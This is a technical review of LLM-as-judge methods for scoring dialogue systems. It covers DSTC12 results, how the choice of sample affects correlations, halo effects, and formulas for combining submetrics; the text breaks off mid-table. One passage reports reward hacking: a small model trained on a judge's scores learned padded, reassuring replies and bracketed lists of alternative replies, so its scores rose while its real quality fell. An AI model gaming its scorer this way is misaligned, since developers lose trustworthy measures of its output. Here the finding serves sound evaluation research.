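Researchers began testing chat models as judges of separate behaviours soon after ChatGPT appeared. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, used ChatGPT-3.5 to detect nine of the behaviours that ABC-Eval counts, in real conversations between people and chatbots. The model often did better than classifiers built for a single behaviour, but worse than human annotators.

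### Ten dimensions at DSTC12

The DSTC12 contest in 2025 tested how well small language models could score whole conversations on ten dimensions. Contestants had 185 conversations for development, then predicted the ratings of 120 new ones. Mendonça and colleagues allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters because they wanted efficient methods that didn't depend on prompting the largest commercial models. For their baseline, they used a single prompt to define all ten dimensions and ask Llama-3-8B to score each from 1 to 5.

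Two teams entered. Elizabeth and colleagues, as Team 1, submitted four systems:

- a set of prompted language models, with a separate prompt for each dimension
- a regression model for each dimension, built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that can read longer texts
- a set of small classifiers
- a hybrid that used prompting for five dimensions and regression for the other five.

Team 2 prompted Qwen2.5-7B and described what the different score levels meant.

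The table gives the Spearman correlations with the students' ratings. The first three columns of figures are the official results, where Team 1's entry is its prompted system. The last column gives the results for Team 1's regression model.

| Dimension | Baseline | Team 1, prompted | Team 2, prompted | Team 1, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.065 | −0.079 | −0.118 | 0.17 |
| Trust | −0.112 | 0.007 | 0.241 | 0.20 |
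| Skill | −0.096 | −0.225 | −0.109 | 0.07 |
| Talent | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.087 | 0.24 |
| Capability | 0.068 | 0.128 | 0.172 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 0.234 | 0.081 | 0.074 | −0.10 |
| Non-repetition | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.222 | 0.14 |
| Proactivity | −0.025 | −0.146 | 0.019 | 0.08 |
| Curiosity | 0.225 | 0.369 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| Overall | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.13 |
| *Average, ignoring signs* | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.15 |
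| *Average, with signs* | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.13 |

The baseline had the highest average correlation, at 0.168. Given two conversations, a judge with that correlation would pick the one that students rated higher only about 55% of the time. The baseline's correlation was highest for non-repetition (0.385), overall quality (0.377) and relevance (0.234), and was close to zero for empathy (0.065).

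### Why the DSTC12 ranking is unreliable

The official average uses the absolute value of each correlation, so a judge gained as much from ranking conversations backwards as from ranking them correctly. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that some contestants may have reversed the scale for certain dimensions, and absolute values avoid penalising them for that. But absolute values also reward judges that really did rank conversations badly. Team 1's classifiers had a correlation of −0.28 on relevance, which counts as better than the baseline's 0.23.

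Reversed scales can't explain all the negative correlations. Elizabeth and colleagues' prompt for proactivity clearly gives 100 to a chatbot that often takes the initiative, yet the scores correlated at −0.146 with the students' ratings.

Ignoring the signs also means that random guesses score above zero. With 120 conversations, their correlations would average zero with the signs and about 0.07 without them, so much of each official average could be noise.

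If the correlations keep their signs, the baseline's average falls to 0.122 and the two teams swap places. Team 1's regression model reaches 0.126, slightly above the baseline, with positive correlations on nine of the ten dimensions. It has about 395 million parameters, a twentieth as many as the baseline. These gaps are too small to show which system was best, but the official ranking depended on how the organisers treated negative correlations.

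Only ten of the 30 official individual correlations are statistically significant by the usual test, which requires a correlation of at least 0.18 in either direction over 120 conversations. Mendonça and colleagues, however, describe most of them as significant. The baseline's results for skill and talent also suggest a lot of noise. Its prompt defined the two dimensions in almost the same words, but its correlation was −0.096 for one and 0.096 for the other.

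### Why the DSTC12 correlations were low

The ratings were hard for the judges to predict because they came from the people who had the conversations, and a transcript shows only part of what those people felt. Each conversation had only one set of ratings, so the noise could not be averaged out. Mendonça and colleagues list six participants for the test set. If each contributed about 20 conversations, much of the variation in scores could come from how generously each person rated, which a judge has no way to predict.

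The baseline prompt's instruction to focus only on the chatbot's responses may have further hurt performance, because a user's thanks or complaints are some of the best evidence of what the user thought.

Performance on the development data also did not predict performance on the test set. Team 1's regression model reached correlations of 0.79 for relevance and proactivity, 0.75 for non-repetition and 0.68 for curiosity on the validation conversations, but none of the four was above 0.14 on the test set. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting, and they also found that the score ranges had changed. For these four dimensions, development scores could run from 0 to 100 but mostly lay between 6 and 10, while test scores ran from 1 to 10.

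Different scales could explain the high validation results. The development set combined conversations from 2023 and 2024, which involved different chatbots. If the two groups were also scored on different scales, a model could predict the scores well just by recognising which group a conversation came from, which would not help on the test set.

Prompted models were less prone to overfitting, but choosing the best of many prompts also fits the system to the data. Team 1's prompted system fell from 0.38 to 0.01 on trust and from 0.33 to −0.22 on skill, while its result for curiosity rose from −0.02 to 0.37. Such swings can be expected with small samples. The system's validation figure for overall quality came from about 30 conversations at most, because fewer than a third of the development conversations had that rating.

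The judges also shared at least one bias. All the automatic scores favoured Mistral, one of the six chatbots in the test set, while the students ranked it significantly lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this is probably why the correlations fell so much from the development set to the test set.

### Stronger judges in 2026

Researchers have since tested much stronger judges on different material. In *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six language models wrote therapy dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with a background in clinical psychology rated 120 of the dialogues on six dimensions, as did the two judges, GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5.

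Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with people on 50 samples from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The four criteria were how close a reply was in meaning to what the person had actually said, whether it included all the relevant information, its style, and what they call intentionality.

*SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use someone's social-media posts to make personal recommendations. Three annotators and two models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max, rated 30 responses for fluency, concreteness and coverage of the user's interests. All five had a checked list of those interests.

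*MultiTalk* (2026) is about speech models that take part in long meetings with several people. It compares scores from Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B with human ratings of 100 samples, 20 from each of five speech models. The published correlations are for groups of dimensions, such as general quality, which combines clarity, relevance, fit with the agenda and contribution to progress.

All the correlations below are Spearman correlations, except possibly those for Claude Opus 4.5, whose type Gandhi and colleagues don't specify.

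| Material | Dimension | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapy dialogues (Meng and colleagues)** | | **GLM-5** | **GPT-5-Nano** |
| | Progress | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| | Depth | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| | Naturalness | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| | Adherence to the counselling method | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| | Coherence | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| | Empathy | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| **Everyday conversation (Gandhi and colleagues)** | | **Claude Opus 4.5** | |
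| | Similarity to the real reply | above 0.5 | |
| | Completeness compared with the real reply | above 0.5 | |
| | Style | 0.35 | |
| | Intentionality | 0.34 | |
| **Personal recommendations (Zhang and colleagues)** | | **GPT-5.5** | **Qwen3.7-Max** |
| | Fluency | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| | Concreteness | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| | Coverage of interests | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| **Meetings (*MultiTalk*)** | | **Gemma-4-31B** | **Qwen3.5-27B** |
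| | General quality | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| | Handling several speakers | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| | Performance in an assigned role | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The strength of the judge explains little of this spread. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than Gemma-4-31B but had much lower correlations, even after what Gandhi and colleagues describe as extensive work on its prompt. The two judges within a study also usually had similar results. The differences between studies probably come mostly from the choice of responses, the dimensions and how people rated them.

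### How the sample changes the correlation

*MultiTalk* measured its high correlations on systems that often failed obviously. On its scale from 0 to 100, people in the original meetings scored 69, while the five speech models averaged between 2.5 and 13. In Chinese, two of the models averaged less than half a point. A judge can get a high correlation on such output just by separating the few decent contributions from the many bad ones.

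This effect can be strong. Suppose half the samples are failures and half are acceptable, and the gap between the two groups' average scores is three times the standard deviation within each group. A judge that could tell the groups apart but ranked samples randomly within them would still have a correlation of 2.25/(2.25 + 1), or 0.69. *MultiTalk*'s figures are therefore good evidence that the judges can detect failure, but much weaker evidence that they can rank two competent systems.

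Zhang and colleagues also made their test easier by choosing ten responses that GPT-5.5 had given low scores, ten medium and ten high. The annotators therefore saw the full range of quality, but the scores were more spread out than in a random sample. If the true correlation in ordinary use were 0.40, doubling the spread of the judge's scores would raise the measured correlation to about 0.66. Selecting by GPT-5.5's scores may also have favoured GPT-5.5 over Qwen3.7-Max.

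The range of quality among the six models also helps explain why the judge predicted fluency so well in that study. The weakest model averaged about 3 out of 5 and the strongest more than 4, whereas current assistants hardly vary in fluency.

In the therapy dialogues, restricted range may have had the opposite effect on empathy. The experts' average scores for two of the six models were 4.95 and 4.97 out of 5, and both judges also gave GPT-5-Nano's dialogues at least 4.9. The judges' scores were useless for ranking these dialogues, but the result doesn't prove that the judges can't detect empathy.

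Small samples add further uncertainty. With 50 samples, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.34 could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.56, so Claude Opus 4.5 may not really be worse at judging style than similarity. With 30 responses, the true value behind GPT-5.5's 0.58 for coverage could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.78.

### How the dimension changes the correlation

Judges seem to do better when they have something definite to compare a response with. Claude Opus 4.5 had the real reply when scoring similarity and completeness, and the *SocialPersona* judges had the list of interests when scoring coverage. Progress in a therapy dialogue is also fairly easy to see in the text, because a reader can check whether the client has moved on from the opening complaint.

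A language model can judge a dimension poorly even when the standard is clear, as happened with adherence to the counselling method. The two experts agreed closely on it (kappa was 0.79), so disagreement between them can't explain why the judges' scores correlated so weakly with theirs (0.16 and 0.17). The counselling manual recommends that more than 70% of a therapist's questions be open ones, such as "What worries you about it?" Only 6.9% of the questions in GPT-5-Nano's dialogues were open, yet both judges gave those dialogues an average of more than 4.5 out of 5 for adherence. The dialogues did meet the manual's standards for reflecting back what the client had said, so a good score was partly justified. But when a dimension has parts that can be counted, it seems better to have the model label each question and a program calculate the percentage.

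Averaging can also make some dimensions look more predictable. *MultiTalk*'s general score combines four dimensions and its multi-party score combines six. If the errors on these dimensions are partly independent, they partly cancel out, so a combined score can have a higher correlation than most of the dimensions in it. StoryMI's figures are for single dimensions, so they don't benefit from averaging.

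A judge that agrees with people on overall quality may still be unable to score the dimensions separately. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) compares ratings of responses in 20 dialogues by two people and two language models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It reports that the models' ratings were close to the people's, while word-overlap scores were not. But the raters gave only an overall rating and a ranking, so the results don't show whether the models can tell a contradictory response from a dull one.

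### Comparing averages for voice agents

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, measured agreement differently. They had human raters, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 retail and telecom conversations with voice agents, then divided the human average on each metric by the model's. A ratio of 1 means the averages were equal.

| Metric | Ratio, retail | Ratio, telecom |
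|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.76 to 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Confirming details when necessary | 0.73 to 0.96 | 1.00 to 1.13 |
| User experience | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| Reaching the goal despite speech-recognition errors | 0.38 to 0.66 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Safety with irreversible actions | 1.19 to 1.75 | 4.03 to 6.08 |

The judges gave much higher scores than people did for whether an agent reached the user's goal after mishearing something. In one set of telecom conversations, three annotators averaged 0.06, 0.11 and 0.07, while the ratio implies an average of about 0.35 for GPT-5. For safety with irreversible actions in the same set, people averaged 0.98 and GPT-5 about 0.16. A gap that large suggests that people and the model interpreted the rubric differently.

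A ratio near 1 shows only that the judge and people gave similar scores on average. If people score two conversations 0 and 1 and the judge scores them 1 and 0, the ratio is exactly 1 although they disagree on both. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges and people stay close on turn efficiency, among other metrics, but the ratios don't show whether they agreed on individual conversations. A ratio far from 1 is a clearer warning, though the judge might still rank the conversations correctly and only need calibration.

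### When a system trains on the judge's scores

A judge that works on ordinary responses can fail once a system is trained to maximize its scores. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the next turn of a conversation, using an untrained copy of the same model as judge. The judge scored only similarity and completeness. Claude Opus 4.5's scores had matched people's best on these two criteria, and the small judge's scores on them correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5.

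The judge's scores rose steadily during training, but the replies got worse. People preferred the model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time before training and never after it. The model had learned to write long replies full of reassurance and needless questions, and sometimes to list several possible replies in brackets, presumably so that one would match.

These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. A stronger judge may therefore be less vulnerable to them, but the more important problem is that the original check used responses from before training.

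### Halo in judges

LLM judges, like human raters, can show a halo effect, in which their scores for different dimensions correlate more strongly than the qualities themselves do.

One way to test whether a judge scores each quality separately is to change a single quality of a reply and see which scores change. Changing a correct reply from "About ten minutes" to "About forty minutes" makes it false but no less sensible. If the judge's score for sensibleness also falls, that score is partly measuring truth.

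Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this systematically in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one aspect of quality, and had people check their effects. The language models often confused the criteria, so an edit aimed at one aspect also changed scores for others. Vague definitions could cause this too, but the confusion remained even though the team had first sorted the overlapping criteria from earlier studies into 11 clearly defined aspects.

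Halo can also make a judge look better than it is, because human ratings contain it too. Suppose half the variance in people's scores on each dimension comes from their general impression and half from the dimension itself. If a judge detects that general impression perfectly but detects nothing specific to any dimension, and the other half of the variance in its scores is random, its scores will have a correlation of 0.5 with people's on every dimension. That would be a respectable result by 2026 standards, but a developer would learn no more from the separate scores than from an overall score.

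Asking for all the scores in one call probably increases the halo effect. The model writes the scores one after another and predicts each from text that includes the earlier ones. After a 2 for relevance and a 2 for skill, another 2 may be more likely regardless of the conversation. Separate calls keep the other scores out of the prompt, but the same flaw in a response can still affect all of them.

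The best direct evidence on separate calls comes from an August 2026 audit of essay scoring, which found that using a separate call for each trait cut halo by about half. It found no credible evidence that the models had more halo than trained human raters. Both findings may well apply to dialogue, but someone would need to repeat the test there, because a conversation has two speakers, many turns and different dimensions to score.

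The dialogue studies don't show whether it's better to score all the dimensions in one call or to use separate calls. DSTC12's baseline scored ten dimensions in one call and ranked above Team 1's separate prompts, but the models and definitions also differed. Gandhi and colleagues preferred separate calls because the judge's reasoning was easier to follow and errors were easier to find, but didn't report whether the scores were more accurate. *MultiTalk* uses one call to identify the speaker's role in the meeting and five more that each score two to five dimensions.

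Separate calls cost more because the model reads the whole conversation each time. Scoring ten dimensions of a 3,000-word conversation means reading 30,000 words instead of 3,000, though some providers charge less for text the model has already processed. A team could compare both methods on a small sample and pay for separate calls only if they make the scores more distinct.

To find out whether the scores measure different things, the team needs to correlate every predicted submetric with every human one, as Mehri and Eskenazi did for USR. If the judge's sensibleness score predicts people's ratings of interestingness as well as it predicts their ratings of sensibleness, it isn't a useful measure of sensibleness, even if both correlations are high.

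## Combining submetrics into an overall score

Developers often need a single overall score as well as separate ones, for example to choose between two versions of a chatbot. They can calculate it from the submetrics, but it will reflect overall quality only if the submetrics cover most of what people care about. It is best to check this using human ratings, because they don't contain the predictors' errors.

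### Predicting the overall rating from the other ratings

For USR, Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a linear regression that predicts people's overall rating of a response from their ratings on the five dimensions. The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the actual overall ratings. They took this as a sign that the five dimensions are thorough enough to reflect overall quality.

The figure is suspiciously high. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.72 on overall quality, so the average of three raters' scores would have a reliability of about 0.89. Even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with that average at only about 0.94 (the square root of 0.89), and with one person's ratings at about 0.85. A regression that beats these limits must be predicting something besides the quality of the response, most likely a halo effect, since the same people gave all six ratings.

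The wording of the overall question also made the overall rating depend on the submetric ratings. The question begins "Given your answers above", and under the instructions only responses without strong flaws can get a 5, so a rater who had just marked a response as unnatural and off topic could hardly give it a 5.

Mehri and Eskenazi describe no held-out data, so they seem to have tested the regression on the same ratings they fitted it to. This is a smaller problem because the regression has only five weights, and five random predictors would explain just 1.4% of the variance across 360 responses. A more useful test would be to predict one rater's overall rating from another rater's five ratings. The USR data would allow this because three people rated each response.

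Even that test couldn't show that the list of dimensions is complete, because raters only mark a response down for faults they notice. None of USR's five questions is about whether a response is true, so a rater who followed the instructions could easily give top overall marks to reply B from the egg example, "About forty minutes at a full boil".

### What mattered to the users

ABC-Eval provides a fairer test because professional annotators labelled the chatbots' behaviours, while the undergraduates who had chatted with them rated the quality of the conversations. For each label, Finch and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the quality rating from that label alone. They measured R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the label explains. Here R² is the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance. The 400 conversations gave the test an 80%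 chance of detecting a label that explained only 2%.

They then repeated the analysis on the 184 pairs of conversations for which the student had a preference, predicting the student's choice from the difference between the two conversations' scores.

| Subject | Labels | Relation to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Commonsense contradiction | Among the strongest |
| Emotion | Empathetic, lack of empathy | Substantial |
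| Relevance | Irrelevant, ignore | Substantial |
| Consistency | Self contradiction, partner contradiction, redundant | Substantial |
| Facts and personal information | Fact usage, fact contradiction, life info, preference info | Weak |

For emotion, relevance and consistency, the behaviour labels generally predicted quality better than graded ratings of the same subject did.

Factual accuracy may matter more than its weak result suggests. Blender2, one of the four chatbots, misstated facts in less than 1% of its responses, and such a rare error can't explain much of the variance in ratings. Students were also unlikely to look up what a chatbot told them. Lapses of common sense were far more frequent, at 15–20% of responses, and anyone can spot them. In HelpSteer, raters had to judge whether answers were correct, and correctness was closely tied to helpfulness. A submetric's regression weight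 therefore depends on what raters notice as well as on how much the submetric matters.

The associations may also partly reflect differences between the four chatbots. If one chatbot was both more empathetic and better liked for some other reason, such as its choice of topics, empathy would appear to predict quality. Testing the labels within each chatbot's 100 conversations would help rule this out.

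### How much each label adds

A dimension can predict quality well and still be redundant. Suppose ratings of relevance explain 20% of the variance in quality and ratings of consistency explain 18%, but the two together explain only 21%. Consistency then adds only one percentage point to what relevance explains, although on its own it looks nearly as important.

Finch and colleagues tested for this with backward stepwise regression. They began with all the measures from one evaluation method except its own rating of quality, removed the one whose removal reduced the fit least, and repeated this until none remained. At each step they kept the 100 best sets of measures, since removing one measure at a time can miss a better combination. They counted a measure as contributing if it raised adjusted R², which penalizes extra predictors.

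Seven behaviour labels were strongly related to quality and clearly distinct: lack of empathy, empathetic, self contradiction, redundant, irrelevant, ignore and commonsense contradiction. The turn-level ratings were similarly distinct, but the dialogue-level ratings were not. Together, the behaviour labels explained more of the variance in quality than any other method's measures did.

ABC-Eval had an advantage in this comparison because it has 16 labels, while the other methods had seven dimensions besides quality. On 400 conversations, 16 random predictors would explain about 4% of the variance and seven about 2%. The adjustment is meant to correct for this, but a small lead for ABC-Eval would still mean little.

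### Reading importance weights

For FED, Mehri and Eskenazi used regression to estimate how much each dimension contributes to the overall rating, then converted the regression weights into percentages.

| Single responses | Importance | Whole conversations | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 18.1% | Likeable | 12.0% |
| Interesting | 16.2% | Understanding | 11.0% |
| Fluent | 14.3% | Coherent | 11.0% |
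| Correct, meaning no misunderstanding | 13.8% | Topic depth | 10.5% |
| Understandable | 10.7% | Flexible | 10.3% |
| Semantically appropriate | 9.9% | Diverse | 10.1% |
| Specific | 9.6% | Inquisitive | 9.5% |
| Engaging | 7.5% | Error recovery | 9.2% |
| | | Informative | 8.0% |
| | | Consistent | 7.9% |

These percentages come from a softmax, which raises e to the power of each weight and divides by the total, so they aren't shares of the variance. If two dimensions have weights of 0.4 and 0, the softmax gives them 60% and 40%, although the second contributes nothing to the overall rating. A negative weight also becomes a positive percentage. The percentages for whole conversations imply that the largest and smallest weights differ by 0.42, but the smallest could be 0.2, 0 or −0.1.

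The softmax may also explain why the conversation-level dimensions look almost equally important. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that these dimensions overlap less in meaning than the response-level ones. But Zhang and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.88 between the conversation-level dimensions in the same ratings, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

Overlap between submetrics also makes their individual weights unreliable. "Interesting" gets 16.2% and "engaging" gets 7.5%, but raters probably treated the two questions as nearly the same. When predictors overlap like this, a regression can give most of the weight to either one, and changing a few ratings could reverse the split. So the table is poor evidence that interest matters twice as much as engagement.

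The weights also differ between people. For USR, Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a separate regression for each of the five people who rated Topical-Chat responses. One rater put the most weight on naturalness, while another put more weight on whether the response used the given fact. All five generally wanted responses to be natural, interesting and suited to the context. Each regression used about 216 responses on average, so some of the differences could be noise. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that developers could adjust the weights to suit a particular user.

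### Averages, weights and a hierarchy

The simplest way to combine submetrics is an unweighted average. A weighted average gives more influence to the submetrics that matter most, but both methods let a good score on one submetric make up for a bad score on another. That is sometimes wrong, because detail adds little to an irrelevant response.

Phy and colleagues designed USL-H to avoid this. Their first formula was

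s = a₁U + a₂·U·S + a₃·U·S·L,

where U is understandability, S is sensibleness and L is likability, each between 0 and 1, and the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1. Likability can itself be a weighted average of several qualities. Multiplication creates the hierarchy, since a response with U = 0 gets nothing for S or L.

The first formula proved unstable in practice. If the understandability predictor wrongly gave a good response a 0, the whole score fell to 0. Phy and colleagues assumed that a response nobody can understand will rarely count as sensible, so S already contains most of the information in U. They simplified the formula to

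s = a₁U + a₂S + a₃·S·L.

The next table applies it to the egg replies, with specificity as L and equal weights. As in USL-H, a detail counts as specific even if it is irrelevant. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores.

| Reply | U | S | L | Flat average | Geometric mean | USL-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
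| B "About forty minutes at a full boil" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C "It depends" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| D "My sister plays the cello" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| E "Minutes egg the ten boil about" | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The flat average gives C and D the same score, although C is a reasonable but unhelpful answer and D isn't an answer. USL-H gives them different scores. It also gives E a 0 without anyone having to decide whether incoherent text can be specific.

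A weighted average could also separate C and D. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, C scores 0.8 and D scores 0.4. But an irrelevant reply with no detail, such as "Good for you", would score 0.2, so mentioning a cello would still raise D's score. With the same weights, USL-H gives both irrelevant replies 0.2.

The ratings that Phy and colleagues collected mostly support the hierarchy. Volunteers gave senseless responses about the same low overall rating whether or not they were specific, and rated sensible responses higher even when they lacked detail. Phy and colleagues also combined the volunteers' submetric ratings in three ways. The Pearson correlation with the overall ratings was 0.80 for a flat average, 0.89 for the geometric mean and 0.95 for USL-H. These correlations are probably too high because the same people gave all the ratings, but this affects all three methods, so the ranking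 is still informative.

The ratings don't support the credit for understandability. The volunteers rated clear but senseless responses almost as low as unintelligible ones, so USL-H with equal weights scores D too high. Phy and colleagues instead blame the volunteers for not considering understandability properly. Their main standard of overall quality is their own formula applied to the volunteers' separate ratings, which unfairly favors an automatic score built with the same formula. The volunteers' direct overall ratings, which Phy and colleagues also used, are a better test.

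### A false reply with a perfect score

Reply B gets a perfect score under every method in the table because none of them includes truth. The obvious remedy is to add a term for factual correctness, T:

s = (U + S + S·L + S·T)/4.

A then scores 1, while B and C both score 0.75, even though "It depends" is much better for a cook than advice to boil an egg for forty minutes.

A larger weight would help, but an average always lets other qualities partly compensate. In ToolTurns, the test of assistants that use tools, correctness makes up 30% of the rubric's total, so a completely incorrect answer could still score 0.70. In one example published by Gholami and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 on the rubric even though it met none of the user's three requests.

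The alternative is a veto, which multiplies the whole score by T. B then scores 0, while A and C keep their scores of 1 and 0.67. D also keeps its score if the veto requires evidence against a claim, since nobody can check whether the sister plays the cello.

A veto makes the overall score depend heavily on the fact-checker, the same problem that led Phy and colleagues to change their formula. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies contain an error, and a checker catches 80 of them but also flags 10% of the 900 correct replies. The veto would set 170 scores to 0, and 90 of those replies would be correct. A softer version multiplies the score by the checker's estimated probability that the reply is true, so a reply given a middling probability loses only part of its score. Developers could also use the veto only where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medical advice, and elsewhere include factual accuracy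 as one more term in the average.

### Whether combining the predictors helped

A formula that combines human ratings well can still work badly with automatic predictors, which are much less accurate. The table compares each combined score with the best single predictor used in that score. The figures are correlations with overall quality, except for Persona-Eval, where they are averages over seven separate dimensions.

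| Metric | Test data | Best single predictor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H, unweighted | 250 responses | 0.687 | 0.685 |
| USL-H, weighted | 250 responses | 0.687 | 0.702 |
| USR | Topical-Chat | 0.325 | 0.419 |
| USR | PersonaChat | 0.481 | 0.469 |
| FineD-Eval | FED, about 125 conversations | 0.530 | 0.655 |
| FineD-Eval | DSTC9, 2,200 conversations | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| FineD-Eval | Persona-Eval, 3,316 conversations | 0.223 | 0.202 |

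The weighted version of USL-H correlated slightly better with volunteers' ratings than its sensibleness predictor alone, with a Pearson correlation of 0.70 against 0.69. But Phy and colleagues took the weights from regressions on those same ratings, so part of the gain could come from fitting the test data. Without the weights, the combined score was no better than sensibleness alone. Phy and colleagues write that performance would fall drastically with only the sensibleness predictor, but their results don't show this.

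They also tried replacing one predictor at a time. Swapping the understandability or specificity predictor for another automatic one made little difference, while a better sensibleness predictor improved the overall score. Using human ratings for understandability or specificity did help, so those dimensions contain useful information that the predictors mostly missed.

On PersonaChat, USR's combined score predicted overall quality less well than its retrieval classifier did alone. Mehri and Eskenazi had picked the best predictor for each of the five dimensions, and on PersonaChat that was the classifier for four of them. The combined score was therefore made from four copies of the classifier's score and a likelihood score that barely correlated with overall quality (0.08). The likelihood score's correlation with interest was only 0.02, compared with the classifier's 0.26. A developer would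 also learn little from four identical submetrics.

The size of USR's gain and loss is uncertain because the paper labels its results inconsistently. The main text labels the USR figures in the table as Spearman correlations, but the appendix labels the same numbers as Pearson correlations. The appendix is probably right, because on Topical-Chat the classifier's Spearman correlation was higher than its Pearson correlation for all five separate dimensions, and only the appendix's labels fit that pattern for overall quality. If so, the Spearman correlations on Topical-Chat are 0.42 for the combined score and 0.41 for the classifier, and on PersonaChat they are 0.41 and 0.61. Combining would then have raised the correlation only slightly on Topical-Chat and lowered it considerably on PersonaChat.

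### FineD-Eval's three predictors

Zhang and colleagues trained FineD-Eval's predictors to tell better conversations from worse ones, using signs of quality that can be detected automatically. For coherence, they ranked original conversations above shuffled ones, and conversations with relevant answers above those with off-topic answers. For likability, they preferred conversations with few contradictions and plenty of positive emotion. For topic depth, they preferred conversations in which the utterances didn't imply one another, since "Talk to you later" adds almost nothing after "See you later".

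They averaged the three scores with equal weights. In a second version, the predictors save a lot of memory by sharing one language model, with a separate output layer for each predictor. This version did about as well, reaching 0.66 for overall quality on FED, 0.23 on DSTC9 and an average of 0.19 on Persona-Eval.

The gain on FED is large partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the three dimensions for their strong correlation with overall quality in the FED ratings, then tested the combination on those same ratings. FED is also by far the smallest of the three datasets. The average only matched the coherence predictor on DSTC9, which comes from an earlier dialogue challenge with ten systems, and did worse on Persona-Eval, where users rated chatbots they had just talked to.

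Zhang and colleagues suggest that the DSTC9 and Persona-Eval ratings may be biased towards coherence, because fewer people rated each conversation and agreement on DSTC9 was lower. Persona-Eval also includes ratings of sensibleness, listening and fluency, to which likability and topic depth may be irrelevant. The combined score did beat coherence alone by 0.01 to 0.02 on interest and enjoyment.

### When adding a predictor helps

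The mixed results have a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose two predictors have the same spread, their correlations with overall quality are r₁ and r₂, and their correlation with each other is c. The correlation of their average with overall quality is

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + c)).

This is higher than r₁ only if r₂/r₁ is greater than √(2(1 + c)) − 1.

| Correlation between the predictors | How strong the second must be, relative to the first |
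|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 90% |

A second predictor can therefore help even if it is weaker than the first, as long as it makes different mistakes. If it largely repeats the first one's predictions, it has to be almost as good to help.

FineD-Eval's results fit this rule. They imply an average correlation among the three predictors of roughly 0.2 on FED and 0.3 on DSTC9. On FED, likability was 92% as strong as coherence and topic depth was 68% as strong, so adding either one helped. On DSTC9, likability was 73% as strong, and adding it to coherence raised the correlation from 0.229 to 0.236. Topic depth was only 46% as strong, and adding it lowered the correlation to 0.213. USR's likelihood score on PersonaChat was less than a fifth as strong as the classifier, so adding it was almost certain to lower the correlation.

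Better weights could help, but USR and USL-H took theirs from regressions on human ratings. Those weights reflect how much people care about a dimension and don't account for how well the predictor measures it. If people care a lot about understandability but its predictor is poor, a large weight mostly adds noise. In Phy and colleagues' tests, replacing a plain average of the predictors with weights from human ratings lowered the correlation from 0.63 to 0.53. A team with enough rated responses can instead fit the weights on the predicted scores, so that a weak predictor gets little weight even if its dimension is important.

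### Changing the formula for a different purpose

Combined scores are useful partly because developers can change what they reward. To show this, Phy and colleagues replaced specificity in USL-H with a classifier that detects emotion. They used DialoGPT to generate 100 candidate responses to each of 50 messages, then selected the response that each metric scored highest. Crowd workers compared the selected responses and chose the one that made more sense and showed more understanding of the other person's feelings.

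| Empathy version of USL-H compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity version of USL-H | 30 | 4 | 16 |
| BERTScore, which compares a response with a reference | 24 | 12 | 14 |
| Sensibleness predictor alone | 22 | 17 | 11 |
| BERT-RUBER | 19 | 17 | 14 |

The new version clearly beat the old specificity version, so changing the formula changed which responses scored highest. But it won only 22 of 39 decided comparisons against the sensibleness predictor alone, which could easily be chance, so adding empathy may have helped only a little. The specificity version may have lost so badly because it gives higher scores to long responses with unusual words, which are rarely the most comforting.

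### Weights chosen by hand

Developers who know what they want from a system can set the weights themselves. The quality rubric in ToolTurns assigns 0.30 to correctness, 0.20 each to consistency, relevance and efficiency, and 0.10 to adaptability. These weights seem reasonable for an assistant that uses tools, but an aspect's influence on the total also depends on how much its scores vary. The last column shows how much each aspect can change the total between the lowest- and highest-scoring of the nine agents.

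| Aspect | Weight | Range of agents' average scores | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
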